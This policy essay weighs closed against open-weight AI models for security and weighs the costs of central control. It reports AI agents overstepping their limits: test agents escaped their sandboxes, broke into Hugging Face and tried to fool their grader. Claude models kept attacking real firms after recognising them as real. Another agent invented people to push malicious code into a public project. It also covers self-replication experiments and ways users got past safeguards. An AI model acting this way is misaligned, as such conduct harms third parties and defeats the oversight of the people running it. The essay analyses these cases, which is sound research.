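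The example favors defenders by assuming that they find every flaw. If they find only 70% of the flaws that the open model will later uncover, 41% of machines will be exposed to each flaw, on average, when the model arrives. This is because every machine will be exposed to the 30% of flaws that defenders missed, while 15.5% of machines will be exposed to each of the others. Under these assumptions, searching thoroughly during the head start matters more than extending it by four months. The 10,000 flaws found through Glasswing are hard to judge because nobody knows how many its partners missed.

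An attacker may also need only one way in. If each of a company's 20 machines independently had a 15.5% chance of being exposed, the chance that at least one was exposed would be 97%. A company tends to patch its machines at the same time, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 15.5%.

When an open model is released, defenders may already have a stronger closed one, and they continue to improve. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes two cases where this is not enough. Some abilities may favour attackers even when defenders have a better model, and if progress nears a ceiling, the leaders lose most of their advantage. The first problem seems less serious for software than for biology, because a patch permanently removes a flaw wherever people install it.

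A column in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, calls keeping dangerous models from criminals "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to concentrate on securing their own systems and those of businesses. The evidence from GLM-5.3 supports the first claim for any period longer than a few months. But a delay of a few months gives defenders time to install fixes, so restricting access and securing systems compete less than the column implies.

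### When closed models refuse to help

Restricting models can also hurt defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff turned to an open-weight model because closed models refused to help. An investigator has to show the model what the intruder did, and a safeguard can easily misclassify a question about an attack as a request to carry one out.

This is the best single piece of evidence for the July letter's claim that defenders need capable models of their own. An open-weight model also let Hugging Face avoid depending on another company's judgment during an emergency. As AISI notes, such a model can also run privately, so a victim doesn't have to send its data to a developer.

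Price matters too, especially to small security teams. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheapest model was less capable on that test, and attackers pay the same low prices.

Developers of closed models can partly fix this by giving trusted defenders versions that refuse less. Axios reported in June that OpenAI had made its GPT-5.5-Cyber model more permissive. But such a scheme only helps organisations that join before they need it. If Hugging Face, one of the best-known companies in AI, couldn't get the help it needed from a closed model, a town council or a small hospital is unlikely to do better.

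Hugging Face may not have needed a model at the frontier of hacking, because reading logs and explaining suspicious code take much less skill than building a new attack on a browser. An open model that was good at this kind of analysis but mediocre at building attacks would have given defenders most of the benefit, though it isn't clear that developers can separate the two skills.

I think wide access will probably favour defenders of well-maintained software in the end, since the makers of that software can search their own code for flaws first and push out repairs automatically. It probably favours attackers against everyone who patches slowly, because downloading a model doesn't give a hospital the staff to use it. The makers of products such as routers could protect many of these users by searching for flaws and sending out fixes without being asked.

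### Attacks so far

The clearest public case of real attackers using an open-weight model, though a modest one, is the malware LameHug. Ukraine's computer emergency team described it in July 2025 and linked it, with moderate confidence, to the Russian military hackers known as APT28. Once on a victim's computer, the program used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder to write commands. It reached the model through Hugging Face's online service, so Hugging Face could have cut off its access.

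In August 2025 the security firm ESET announced that it had found ransomware powered by OpenAI's gpt-oss, but researchers at New York University had built it as an experiment.

The most serious known cases, including the break-in at Hugging Face, involve closed models. In September 2025, hackers whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude against about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. Closed models dominate the known cases partly because they have been stronger and partly because their developers can see how people use them. Anthropic noticed the campaign on its own service and banned the accounts. If the hackers had run a model on their own servers, investigators might have found the break-ins without learning that AI was involved.

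Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that this privacy is what will change crime. Criminal hacking involves many jobs, from breaking in to moving money, and Saxe expects private agents to help with several of them at once. A person could direct a team of agents and step in only occasionally. This seems plausible, but it is a forecast about what criminals could do, made before GLM-5.3 existed.

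As of the end of October 2026, nobody seems to have publicly linked a major break-in to GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3. This is only slightly reassuring, because two months is a short time for a criminal group to adopt a tool, a victim to notice the break-in and an investigator to publish the findings.

The figures on losses also can't show whether open models have made things worse. The FBI's latest figures cover 2025, before any of these models came out, and mostly concern fraud. The FBI won't publish its total for 2026 until next year. Open models catch up with closed ones within months, so an annual count is too slow to guide decisions about releases.

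## AI agents that act on the internet without permission

An AI agent can cause harm even when its user isn't malicious. The user sets a goal and the model chooses the steps, which may include a harmful one that nobody asked for. People who debate hacking tools usually assume that somebody wants to attack. That assumption fits the web because the web carries what people send, and a fraudulent email normally comes from a fraudster.

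This is a difference of degree. The Morris worm also broke into computers its author had never heard of, but Morris had written every method it used. If one method fails, an AI agent can try others, including ones its owner never thought of.

Bengio and colleagues separate malicious use of AI from malfunctions, which they divide into unreliable performance and loss of control. Agents could therefore cause harm in any of these three ways.

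The first is misuse, where a person tells the agent to do something harmful. Hackers whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state did this with Claude in 2025.

An agent can also make a mistake in ordinary work. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and told it not to act without her approval. The agent lost that instruction when it condensed its record of a long task, and it deleted messages until she ran to her computer and stopped it.

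An agent can competently pursue a goal its owner didn't intend. For example, a programmer may tell an agent to make a program pass its tests, and the agent may rewrite the tests instead of fixing the program.

Account bans and identity checks are mainly useful against misuse. They do little to stop an honest owner's agent from making a mistake or pursuing the wrong goal.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

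In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could turn known software flaws into working attacks. It had switched off the filters that normally block this, to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access, but weaknesses in an internal service that supplied the agents with software let them contact one another and get online. Most of the trouble came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, although GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

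METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, sent two staff members to OpenAI to investigate, along with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used a message board that one of them had set up. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

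Many of these agents had accidentally been given impossible tasks, because the flaw they had to exploit could not be exploited. Within hours they had worked out which answers would pass. But they wrongly assumed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, so they looked for ways to fool it. OpenAI had never switched that check on. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal solutions.

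"Motive" here is shorthand for a pattern in what the agents wrote and did. In their written reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board still joined in quickly, and they mentioned helping their "peers" in their reasoning.

METR's account has some limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and couldn't run the research model themselves. They also relied on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts.

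OpenAI reports that its agents ran code on 41 of the machines that process Hugging Face's datasets, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the company's public models or datasets.

OpenAI had missed several chances to prevent this. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and staff traced it to agents in the same kind of test. On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had brought down the software service, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, added restrictions and let the tests resume on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

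Hugging Face noticed the break-in first, through a monitoring system that uses AI to separate real threats from routine alerts. It cut off the intruders on 13 July and announced the attack on 16 July. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

A new alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to files containing Hugging Face credentials. On 20 July they realised that their own agents were probably responsible, and stopped the tests. By 25 July OpenAI had halted all training and use of the research model. Most of the attack had already ended by itself, because many agents' runs finished on 12 July for reasons METR doesn't know.

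### Incidents in Anthropic's and AISI's tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the test environment, had left the connection open.

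In four of the runs, the invented target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In each run, the model eventually identified the system as real in its reasoning but continued the attack.

In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 systems, including a scanner at a security company. The model then used the company's credentials to gain further access. It had noted in its reasoning that this would be a real attack if the internet were real, but then took the system date, 2026, as evidence that the setting was staged.

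In the last incident, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic thinks these incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, since Claude was doing its assigned task under a false belief. This explanation is reasonable for the last incident but fits Opus 4.7 less well, since that model continued after its belief had changed. Anthropic is somewhat encouraged that only the newest model stopped, but acknowledges that three incidents are too few to establish a trend.

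The earliest incidents date from April, but nobody at Anthropic noticed them until the review in late July. The two organisations Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed them either.

The British government's AISI had a similar incident that month, which its *Incident Report* describes. AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters to learn what a capable attacker could achieve. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

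Most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's sustained attempt to get malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent invented several people to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent was attempting in a few days what the XZ saboteur had spent years doing.

On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped every run within an hour. They found no resulting harm, though AISI says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it. In some runs, faulty instructions had made the challenge look impossible to solve within the rules, but agents also broke the rules when the instructions were correct. AISI can't yet say to what extent the agents treated the people they were deceiving as part of a fictional exercise.

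These results don't show how often an ordinary agent would behave this way, because all three organisations had given the models hacking tasks with safeguards switched off. Anthropic found this behaviour in about one run in 23,500 and AISI in about one in 12, so the rate probably depends heavily on the task, the model and the internet connection.

### What control over the models achieved

The models in these incidents were closed, and the organisations running them had good reason to want them to behave. Restricting who may use a model therefore doesn't protect against what the developer's own agents do. OpenAI and Anthropic both say the safeguards on their public services would have detected or blocked the behaviour. That's plausible, but it means the newest and least understood models sometimes run with the least protection.

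OpenAI's control over the model did help afterwards. OpenAI had detailed records of what its agents had done and gave METR over a thousand transcripts. It removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, reported the flaws to the company that makes the software service, and restricted access to the research model's weights. On 29 July it found one more version of the model still in use and shut that down too. If the weights had been public, OpenAI could have shut down only its own copies.

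It also helped that the agents' owner came forward. When Hugging Face announced the attack, it didn't know which model the intruder had used, or whether it was open or closed. Its records included the name of an OpenAI server, but the two companies connected their investigations only after OpenAI found the stolen credentials and got in touch. A criminal running an open-weight model on a rented server would not have contacted Hugging Face.

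Nobody can take back a published model, but an agent that uses one normally stops when its owner turns off the server. The danger comes from owners who want the harm, don't care about it or don't notice it. OpenAI, which has a security team, took 12 days to notice that its agents had got online. A hobbyist might take longer, but would be running a handful of agents rather than 1,200.

The incidents are also an argument for openness. OpenAI's research model became dangerous out of public view, and outsiders learned about it because it broke into a well-known company. If developers published comparable models as they built them, somebody would misuse the early, weaker ones, and governments would have some warning before stronger ones arrived. That could work if the first incidents were small and investigators could trace them to a model. But the warning would come from attacks on other people's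 computers, and the weaker models would remain available afterward.

### Whether an agent could survive without an owner

Turning off an agent may not stop it if it can move to another computer first. To keep running without an owner, it would need a model, a computer powerful enough to run that model, a way to pay for the computer or use it without paying, and a way to avoid being removed.

An agent built on a closed model depends on the developer's service unless it steals the weights, whereas one built on an open-weight model can download them.

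AISI has tested many of the other skills with a set of tasks called RepliBench. The tasks include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud company. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 tasks. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

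The models did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power. They were much weaker at installing themselves on a new machine and keeping their access to it. AISI considered them unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete all the steps in order without anyone noticing. The tasks are simplified, and many use imitations of real services.

The tests are therefore better at ruling out the danger than at confirming it. A model that can't do the separate tasks probably can't replicate on its own, but AISI doesn't claim that a model that can do them all could complete the whole sequence. The institute also said there was "not yet evidence" of models trying to replicate spontaneously, quoted in Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. These results predate the models of 2026, which are far better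 at hacking.

In 2026, Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether AI agents could break into a vulnerable computer, copy over their weights and software, and start a working copy that could do the same again. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) reports that a small open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, succeeded in 33% of attempts while running on a single high-end graphics processor. A larger Qwen model succeeded in 19%. In one run, after a single prompt, the smaller model spread across computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers ended the run after three stages, with the last copy still working.

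The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that agents' success rate at doing this rose from 6% to 81% in a year. The 81% is for a closed model, which had no access to its own weights and installed an open-weight model on the new machine instead. This makes the figure less alarming than it sounds, but it also means that an agent built on a closed model could leave behind a successor that its developer cannot switch off.

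Palisade's researchers told their agents to replicate and supplied computers that were easy to break into. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, outside experts said they worried more about criminals using agents to automate familiar attacks than about AI getting out of control on its own. The two dangers overlap, because a criminal could set an agent loose and then lose control of it.

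The agent's size makes it harder to spread. A model with 27 billion weights takes up about 54 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per weight, and takes 72 minutes to send over a connection of 100 megabits per second, whereas the Slammer worm was 376 bytes long. The receiving machine also needs an expensive processor, which rules out nearly all of the cameras and routers that Mirai infected. The agent can instead run only its control software on a cheap machine and send requests to a model elsewhere, but then whoever hosts that model can block it.

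Later agents can also continue an effort after the agents that began it have stopped. On 19 July, agents built on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access. In AISI's test, an agent left public messages and reusable accounts, which later agents found and used. Neither case involved an agent copying itself, but both show that clean-up requires removing what agents leave behind as well as stopping them.

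### When copying outpaces removal

Suppose some agents did get loose and could copy themselves. Let *c* be the number of new copies that each running copy makes per day, and *r* the share of copies that people remove per day. If *N* copies are running at the start and neither rate changes, the number after *t* days is:

*N* × (1 + *c* − *r*)^*t*

The number of copies grows only while *c* is larger than *r*. Defenders can therefore win without finding every copy at once if they remove copies faster than new ones appear.

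A fixed worm usually loses this race because it depends on particular flaws, and *c* falls as people patch them. An adaptive agent may find other flaws, so *c* may fall more slowly or not at all.

The following example uses invented rates and starts with 100 copies of a worm and 100 copies of an AI agent. Each copy of the worm makes 0.5 new copies on the first day, and patching then cuts this rate by a fifth each day. Each copy of the agent makes only 0.25 new copies a day, because the machines it needs are scarcer, but this rate stays constant. People remove 20% of the worm's copies each day. The last two columns show the agent at two different removal rates.

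| Day | Fixed worm, 20% removed daily | Adaptive agent, 20% removed daily | Adaptive agent, 30% removed daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 115 | 163 | 60 |
| 20 | 17 | 265 | 36 |
| 30 | 2 | 432 | 21 |

The worm spreads faster at first and peaks at about 185 copies on day 5, but it has almost disappeared by day 30. The agent starts slowly and keeps growing. Raising the removal rate from 20% to 30% reverses that growth, so modest improvements in detection could matter a lot when the two rates are close.

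Nobody has measured either rate outside a laboratory. In Palisade's four-country run, each stage took about 54 minutes. At that pace, each copy would make about 27 more a day, and defenders would have to remove the average copy within an hour. The real rate would be much lower, since most computers are better protected than the ones in the experiment and few have a suitable processor. The formula also leaves out the limited supply of suitable machines, which limits growth.

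Removing these agents might be easier in some ways than removing earlier malware, because owners of expensive processors tend to notice when something else is using them, and cloud companies can shut down a machine remotely. But a cloud company might have no reason to investigate an agent that paid its bills. The copies could also be in several countries, which Palisade expects would make a shutdown a legal nightmare. And they might have no central server to disconnect, unlike McColo's spam networks, which internet providers cut off.

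Better models will probably raise *c*, especially if small ones that run on ordinary computers learn to hack well. Defenders can use the same technology to raise *r*, as Hugging Face did when it used AI to detect its intruders. On current evidence, an agent seems unlikely to survive for long without an owner, but the idea is no longer far-fetched.

### Agents that the public runs

People outside the big companies have been running agents with little supervision since early 2026. The best-known software for this is OpenClaw, which the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published under an earlier name in November 2025. This free, open-source program turns a language model into an assistant that can use its owner's files, email and messaging apps. Summer Yue's email agent ran on it. Anyone can install OpenClaw without permission, just as anyone can set up a website. The owner also chooses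 the model, which can be an open-weight model that no developer monitors.

In January 2026 the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a forum where agents post and people are only supposed to read. Agents there appeared to found a religion and discuss hiding their conversations from humans, which alarmed many readers. The security company Wiz then found that Moltbook had left its database open, so outsiders could alter posts. The site's 1.5 million registered agents belonged to only about 17,000 people. Nobody could be sure which of the strange messages agents had written without prompting, so Moltbook is poor evidence that agents organise themselves. The message board at OpenAI is much better evidence, because METR could read the agents' reasoning as well as their posts.

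Some of OpenClaw's problems are familiar from the open web. Koi Security examined 2,857 add-ons in the software's public collection and found that 341 were malicious, many of them designed to steal passwords. Attackers have long tricked people into installing malware, but it can do more harm through an agent that has access to its owner's accounts.

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. In February 2026 he rejected a code change from an OpenClaw agent because the project wanted a person to answer for each contribution. The agent looked into his past work and published an article accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. As far as anyone knows, its owner hadn't told it to do this. The article did limited damage, but a more capable agent could have done the same to thousands of people, or invented something worse.

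The known harm from publicly run agents has so far mostly been lost emails, stolen credentials and harassment. There seems to be no well-documented case of an agent that escaped its owner's control and kept itself running. This is mildly reassuring, given how many people have tried the software and how carelessly some set it up. But the record covers less than a year, and much of it comes from models weaker than the ones people can now download.

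The record is also patchy because nobody keeps a list of these agents or who runs them. Shambaugh could see the agent's account but couldn't identify the person behind it. The owner eventually came forward anonymously and admitted to supervising the agent very little.

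## What central control costs and where it fails

OpenAI could shut down the research model that attacked Hugging Face because nobody else had its weights. The same control lets a company, or a government that can give it orders, take a model away from people who have done nothing wrong, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June 2026.

### The June 2026 shutdown

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to cut off every foreign national, including those who lived in the United States or worked for the company, from its two most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had more safeguards and was available to the general public, while Mythos 5 was available only to a limited group of customers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that the company would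 disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying.

*White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Amazon told officials about a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a bypass. Anthropic argued that if a narrow bypass justified a recall, no company could release a new model.

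The controls lasted 18 days. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that the Commerce Department let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5 from 26 June and lifted the rest of the controls on 30 June. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases, and report malicious activity. OpenAI meanwhile held back the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and offered the model only to vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had no objection to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

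The legal basis was weak. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence to export something. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, yet it covered foreigners from everywhere. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if the technology itself changes hands. Fable's users send questions and get answers, but never receive the weights. The same rules don't restrict giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes recover the source code from it. This weakens a reply Commerce might make, that a rival who collects enough answers can copy much of the model. One company sued on 23 June, a week before Commerce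 gave way.

The government never published its evidence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that some people suspected officials of singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had labelled a supply chain risk in February. When orders like this are private, outsiders can't tell whether such a suspicion is fair.

The order also reached only models that had a gatekeeper. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that open-weight models have so far escaped export restrictions because nobody can contain them after publication. Haitham Mengad, who co-founded a music company, told the newspaper Dawn that losing access to Fable made him see open models as an alternative. Z.ai released a good one, GLM-5.2, at around the same time.

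The number of customers who switched is harder to determine. Dawn reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, fell from 55% to 33% between January and June. Most of that period came before the order, and open models were already attracting people because they were cheaper.

The shutdown did less damage than it might have because Anthropic's other models and its competitors' models stayed available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that companies whose software automatically switched to Anthropic's newest model would be the worst affected. If one company had supplied the only good model, all its customers would have been affected as badly.

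### Renting from a few companies

Ben Brooks, who writes on technology policy, warned in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) that American companies were getting into the habit of releasing older or weaker models and keeping their best ones closed. He calls the likely result "digital feudalism", in which workers and small businesses "must rent their digital plows from a handful of companies".

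Brooks makes the familiar practical argument that a hospital can test and retrain a downloaded model and keep patients' data on its own machines. He also thinks that safety laws favour closed models even when they apply the same rules to everyone, because a developer that has published its model's weights, unlike one that still controls its model, cannot comply with a licence or limit its liability for misuse.

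The feudal comparison goes too far while customers can switch AI developers more easily than serfs could switch lords. Oren Michels, who runs a company called Barndoor AI, told Dawn that no large company now buys from only one AI developer, whereas some did a year and a half earlier. Brooks also wrote in August 2025 that the best models gave bad actors only a negligible advantage. That claim is no longer believable for hacking. He does accept, though, that closed access measurably reduces some risks, and he would let governments require independent tests before release.

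Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, compares AI with the internet more directly in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He likens today's leading AI companies to the telephone and computing giants of the internet's early years, which had every incentive to build a closed system they controlled. He argues that the internet ended up open because particular people chose openness, including Vint Cerf, who helped design its protocols, and Tim Berners-Lee.

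This is good history, but it leaves out the cost. Anyone could adopt Cerf's protocols almost for free, while training a leading AI model costs billions of dollars, so deciding to be open isn't enough unless somebody pays for it. Konwinski knows this, and wants governments, philanthropists and companies to fund a shared research centre with enough computing power to work on the strongest models.

Governments have also opened up networks without removing the gatekeeper. AT&T long barred Americans from attaching most other companies' equipment to its telephone lines, until regulators ended the ban in 1968. The company still ran the network, but it lost some of its power to decide how people used it.

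Konwinski's best example of unaccountable power is a small policy change at Anthropic. The company adopted a policy that could quietly make its model's answers worse when a customer seemed to be using them to train a competing system. Anthropic had a real problem with rivals copying its models, but a researcher who relied on those answers could have published false findings without knowing the answers had been made worse. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers objected.

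Konwinski complains that universities can hardly work with the most advanced systems, even though universities produced much of the science behind them. If only a company's employees can study its model closely, the public has to rely on what the company decides to test and publish.

People with very different politics share these worries. The libertarian Cato Institute fears that limits on open models would make it easier for governments to interfere with access to information. A 2024 essay from the British think tank Chatham House argued that central control of AI is itself a danger to society, and that licensing developers would tend to protect the largest ones. Greg Casar, a member of Congress who wants to ban superintelligent AI, complains in Common Dreams that society is "counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction".

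Elizabeth Seger, of the Tony Blair Institute, thinks preventing concentrated power is the clearest argument for open models, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Yet Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued that some highly capable models should not be open, at least at first. Both views can be right, because concentrated power is a general drawback of keeping models closed, but a particular model may still be dangerous enough to justify keeping it closed.

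### What Anthropic caught

A company that runs its own model can see things nobody else can. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company broke up between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases of biological research that could have supported weapons development.

In May an automatic filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system better. The application described the researchers as civilians, but Anthropic linked the work to a military research institute, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*. In another case, a scientist exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning research on bird flu. Filters blocked the scientist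 from using Anthropic's most capable models, and the company judged that the weaker ones had helped only a little.

The people involved were working scientists, and CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* notes that Anthropic couldn't say they meant any harm. Similar research can lead to vaccines. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that the company also reviewed 30 days of activity and found about 35 potentially concerning research projects. Some were probably legitimate, so the filters may be stopping useful science too.

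The cases therefore don't prove that Anthropic prevented an attack, but they do show that people with the skill and laboratories to do dangerous work are using AI models for it. Trials with novices can't show this. If the same scientists had used a downloaded model, no developer would have known.

### What got past the gates

In the chikungunya case, the operator reached Claude through an outside platform that automatically sent refused requests to less cautious models. Anthropic banned the accounts and helped take down the networks that relayed the requests, but the operator came back with new identities.

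Some users hid their purpose well enough to get real help. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests, but the group disguised its aims and spread the work over many conversations. It test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built simulation software that worked without Claude.

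A harmful operation can also consist of conversations that each look innocent. The operators of a network of fake dating apps had Claude play thousands of imaginary people, who sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Each exchange resembled ordinary role play, and only someone who saw the business behind it would have known that the apps' users thought they were talking to real people.

Thieves can gain access through somebody else's account. Criminals connected with the extortion group ShinyHunters stole a company's API key, a password that lets software use the model, and used it to attack other organisations for about three weeks. Stealing the model's weights would be far worse. No such theft has been publicly confirmed, but a well-run one might stay secret.

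These are all cases that Anthropic eventually found, and nobody can count the ones it missed. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million it reported for the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026). The rise could reflect more abuse, better detection or more fake accounts per abuser, so it is weak evidence of how much abuse went undetected.

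### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, lets a rival copy part of a closed model without stealing anything from the developer's computers. Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic forbids rivals from distilling Claude.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies in February of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. NDTV's *Anthropic Accuses 3 Chinese Companies Of Mass AI Data Harvesting* attributes about 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic's allegations in September were much larger:

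| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges alleged | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The averages for Alibaba and Moonshot are correct only if their campaigns ran for the full three months. Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' questions to Claude and showed those customers Claude's answers. If so, those customers, who used the companies' websites instead of downloading their models, got neither the model they chose nor the privacy that open weights can offer.

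All these figures come from one company's accusations against its competitors. Liu (2026), in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*, points out that Anthropic used the February allegations to argue for restrictions on chip exports, which it already supported. OpenAI had made similar complaints to Congress that month, but outsiders can't check the figures. It is also unclear how much distillation contributed to the Chinese models, whose developers do plenty of their own research.

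In the most revealing case, Z.ai allegedly tried to learn hacking skills from Fable before releasing GLM-5.3, but gave up because Fable's safeguards got in the way. It is then said to have turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, whose safeguards Z.ai's staff considered weaker. If this is right, Fable's strong safeguards worked but made little difference, because Z.ai could use a model with weaker ones.

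Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos 5, which the public couldn't use. Limiting access to a few chosen organisations may be the best protection against copying, but it also gives them an advantage over everyone else.

### If control only buys time

The leaks strengthen an argument against control that takes the form of a dilemma:

1. Dangerous abilities either reach open models within months of appearing in closed ones, or they don't.
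2. If they do, control only buys a little time.
3. If they don't, a few companies or governments keep a powerful technology to themselves.
4. A little time isn't worth the costs of control, and lasting power of that kind is unacceptable.
5. So control is a mistake either way.

Premise 1 is logically true, but it treats the delay as fixed. The delay depends partly on how well companies prevent distillation and on who can buy advanced chips, and it can differ between abilities. Open models have so far usually followed within months, so premise 2 describes the present better than premise 3.

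The word "only" is the weak part of premise 2. In an invented example, companies keep a new ability closed for four months. If everyone had it and nobody improved their defences, it would cause the same harm every month. The table gives the share of the harm over five years that this delay prevents.

| What defenders do | Harm prevented by the delay |
|---|---|
| Start at once, and reduce the monthly harm by a tenth each month | 34% |
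| Start only when the open model arrives, then make the same progress | Almost none |
| Never make any progress | 7% |

The time is valuable if defenders use it. Anthropic aimed for the result in the top row when it gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders first. Supporters of open weights expect something closer to the middle row, because most defenders weren't selected and can't prepare for a model they have never used. Both could be right, Anthropic about defenders like a browser maker and the supporters of open weights about defenders like a small hospital.

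Premise 4 also combines the drawbacks of two incompatible situations. If open models catch up in four months, control prevents less harm, but the companies with the best models also lose their advantage quickly. If open models never catch up, control concentrates power much more, but it also protects better against misuse. The benefits and harms of control tend to rise together, and whether the benefits are larger depends on evidence that the dilemma doesn't provide.

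One important exception is that if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a company could use a four-month lead to build a larger one. A short lead might then turn into lasting power, and people who expect this have more reason to fear central control than the current gap alone would justify.

### Several gates without one ruler

Premise 3 is most alarming if control means a single gatekeeper, and the web has worked without one. For AI, Brooks lists several possible gatekeepers, from banks that block payments to suppliers that refuse to sell dangerous materials.

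Independent gates can be arranged in two ways, with opposite effects. Several companies may offer similar models, so someone refused by one can try another. Or a person may have to pass several stages, such as an AI company, a DNA supplier and a bank. Suppose every gate stops 90% of attackers and wrongly refuses 5% of honest users, and errors at one gate are independent of errors at the others. Everyone keeps trying until they get in or run out of gates.

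| Arrangement | Attackers who get through | Honest users shut out |
|---|---|---|
| One gate | 10% | 5% |
| Three rival companies, any of which can say yes | 27% | 0.01% |
| Three stages with one gatekeeper each | 0.1% | 14% |
| Three stages with three rivals at each | 2% | 0.04% |

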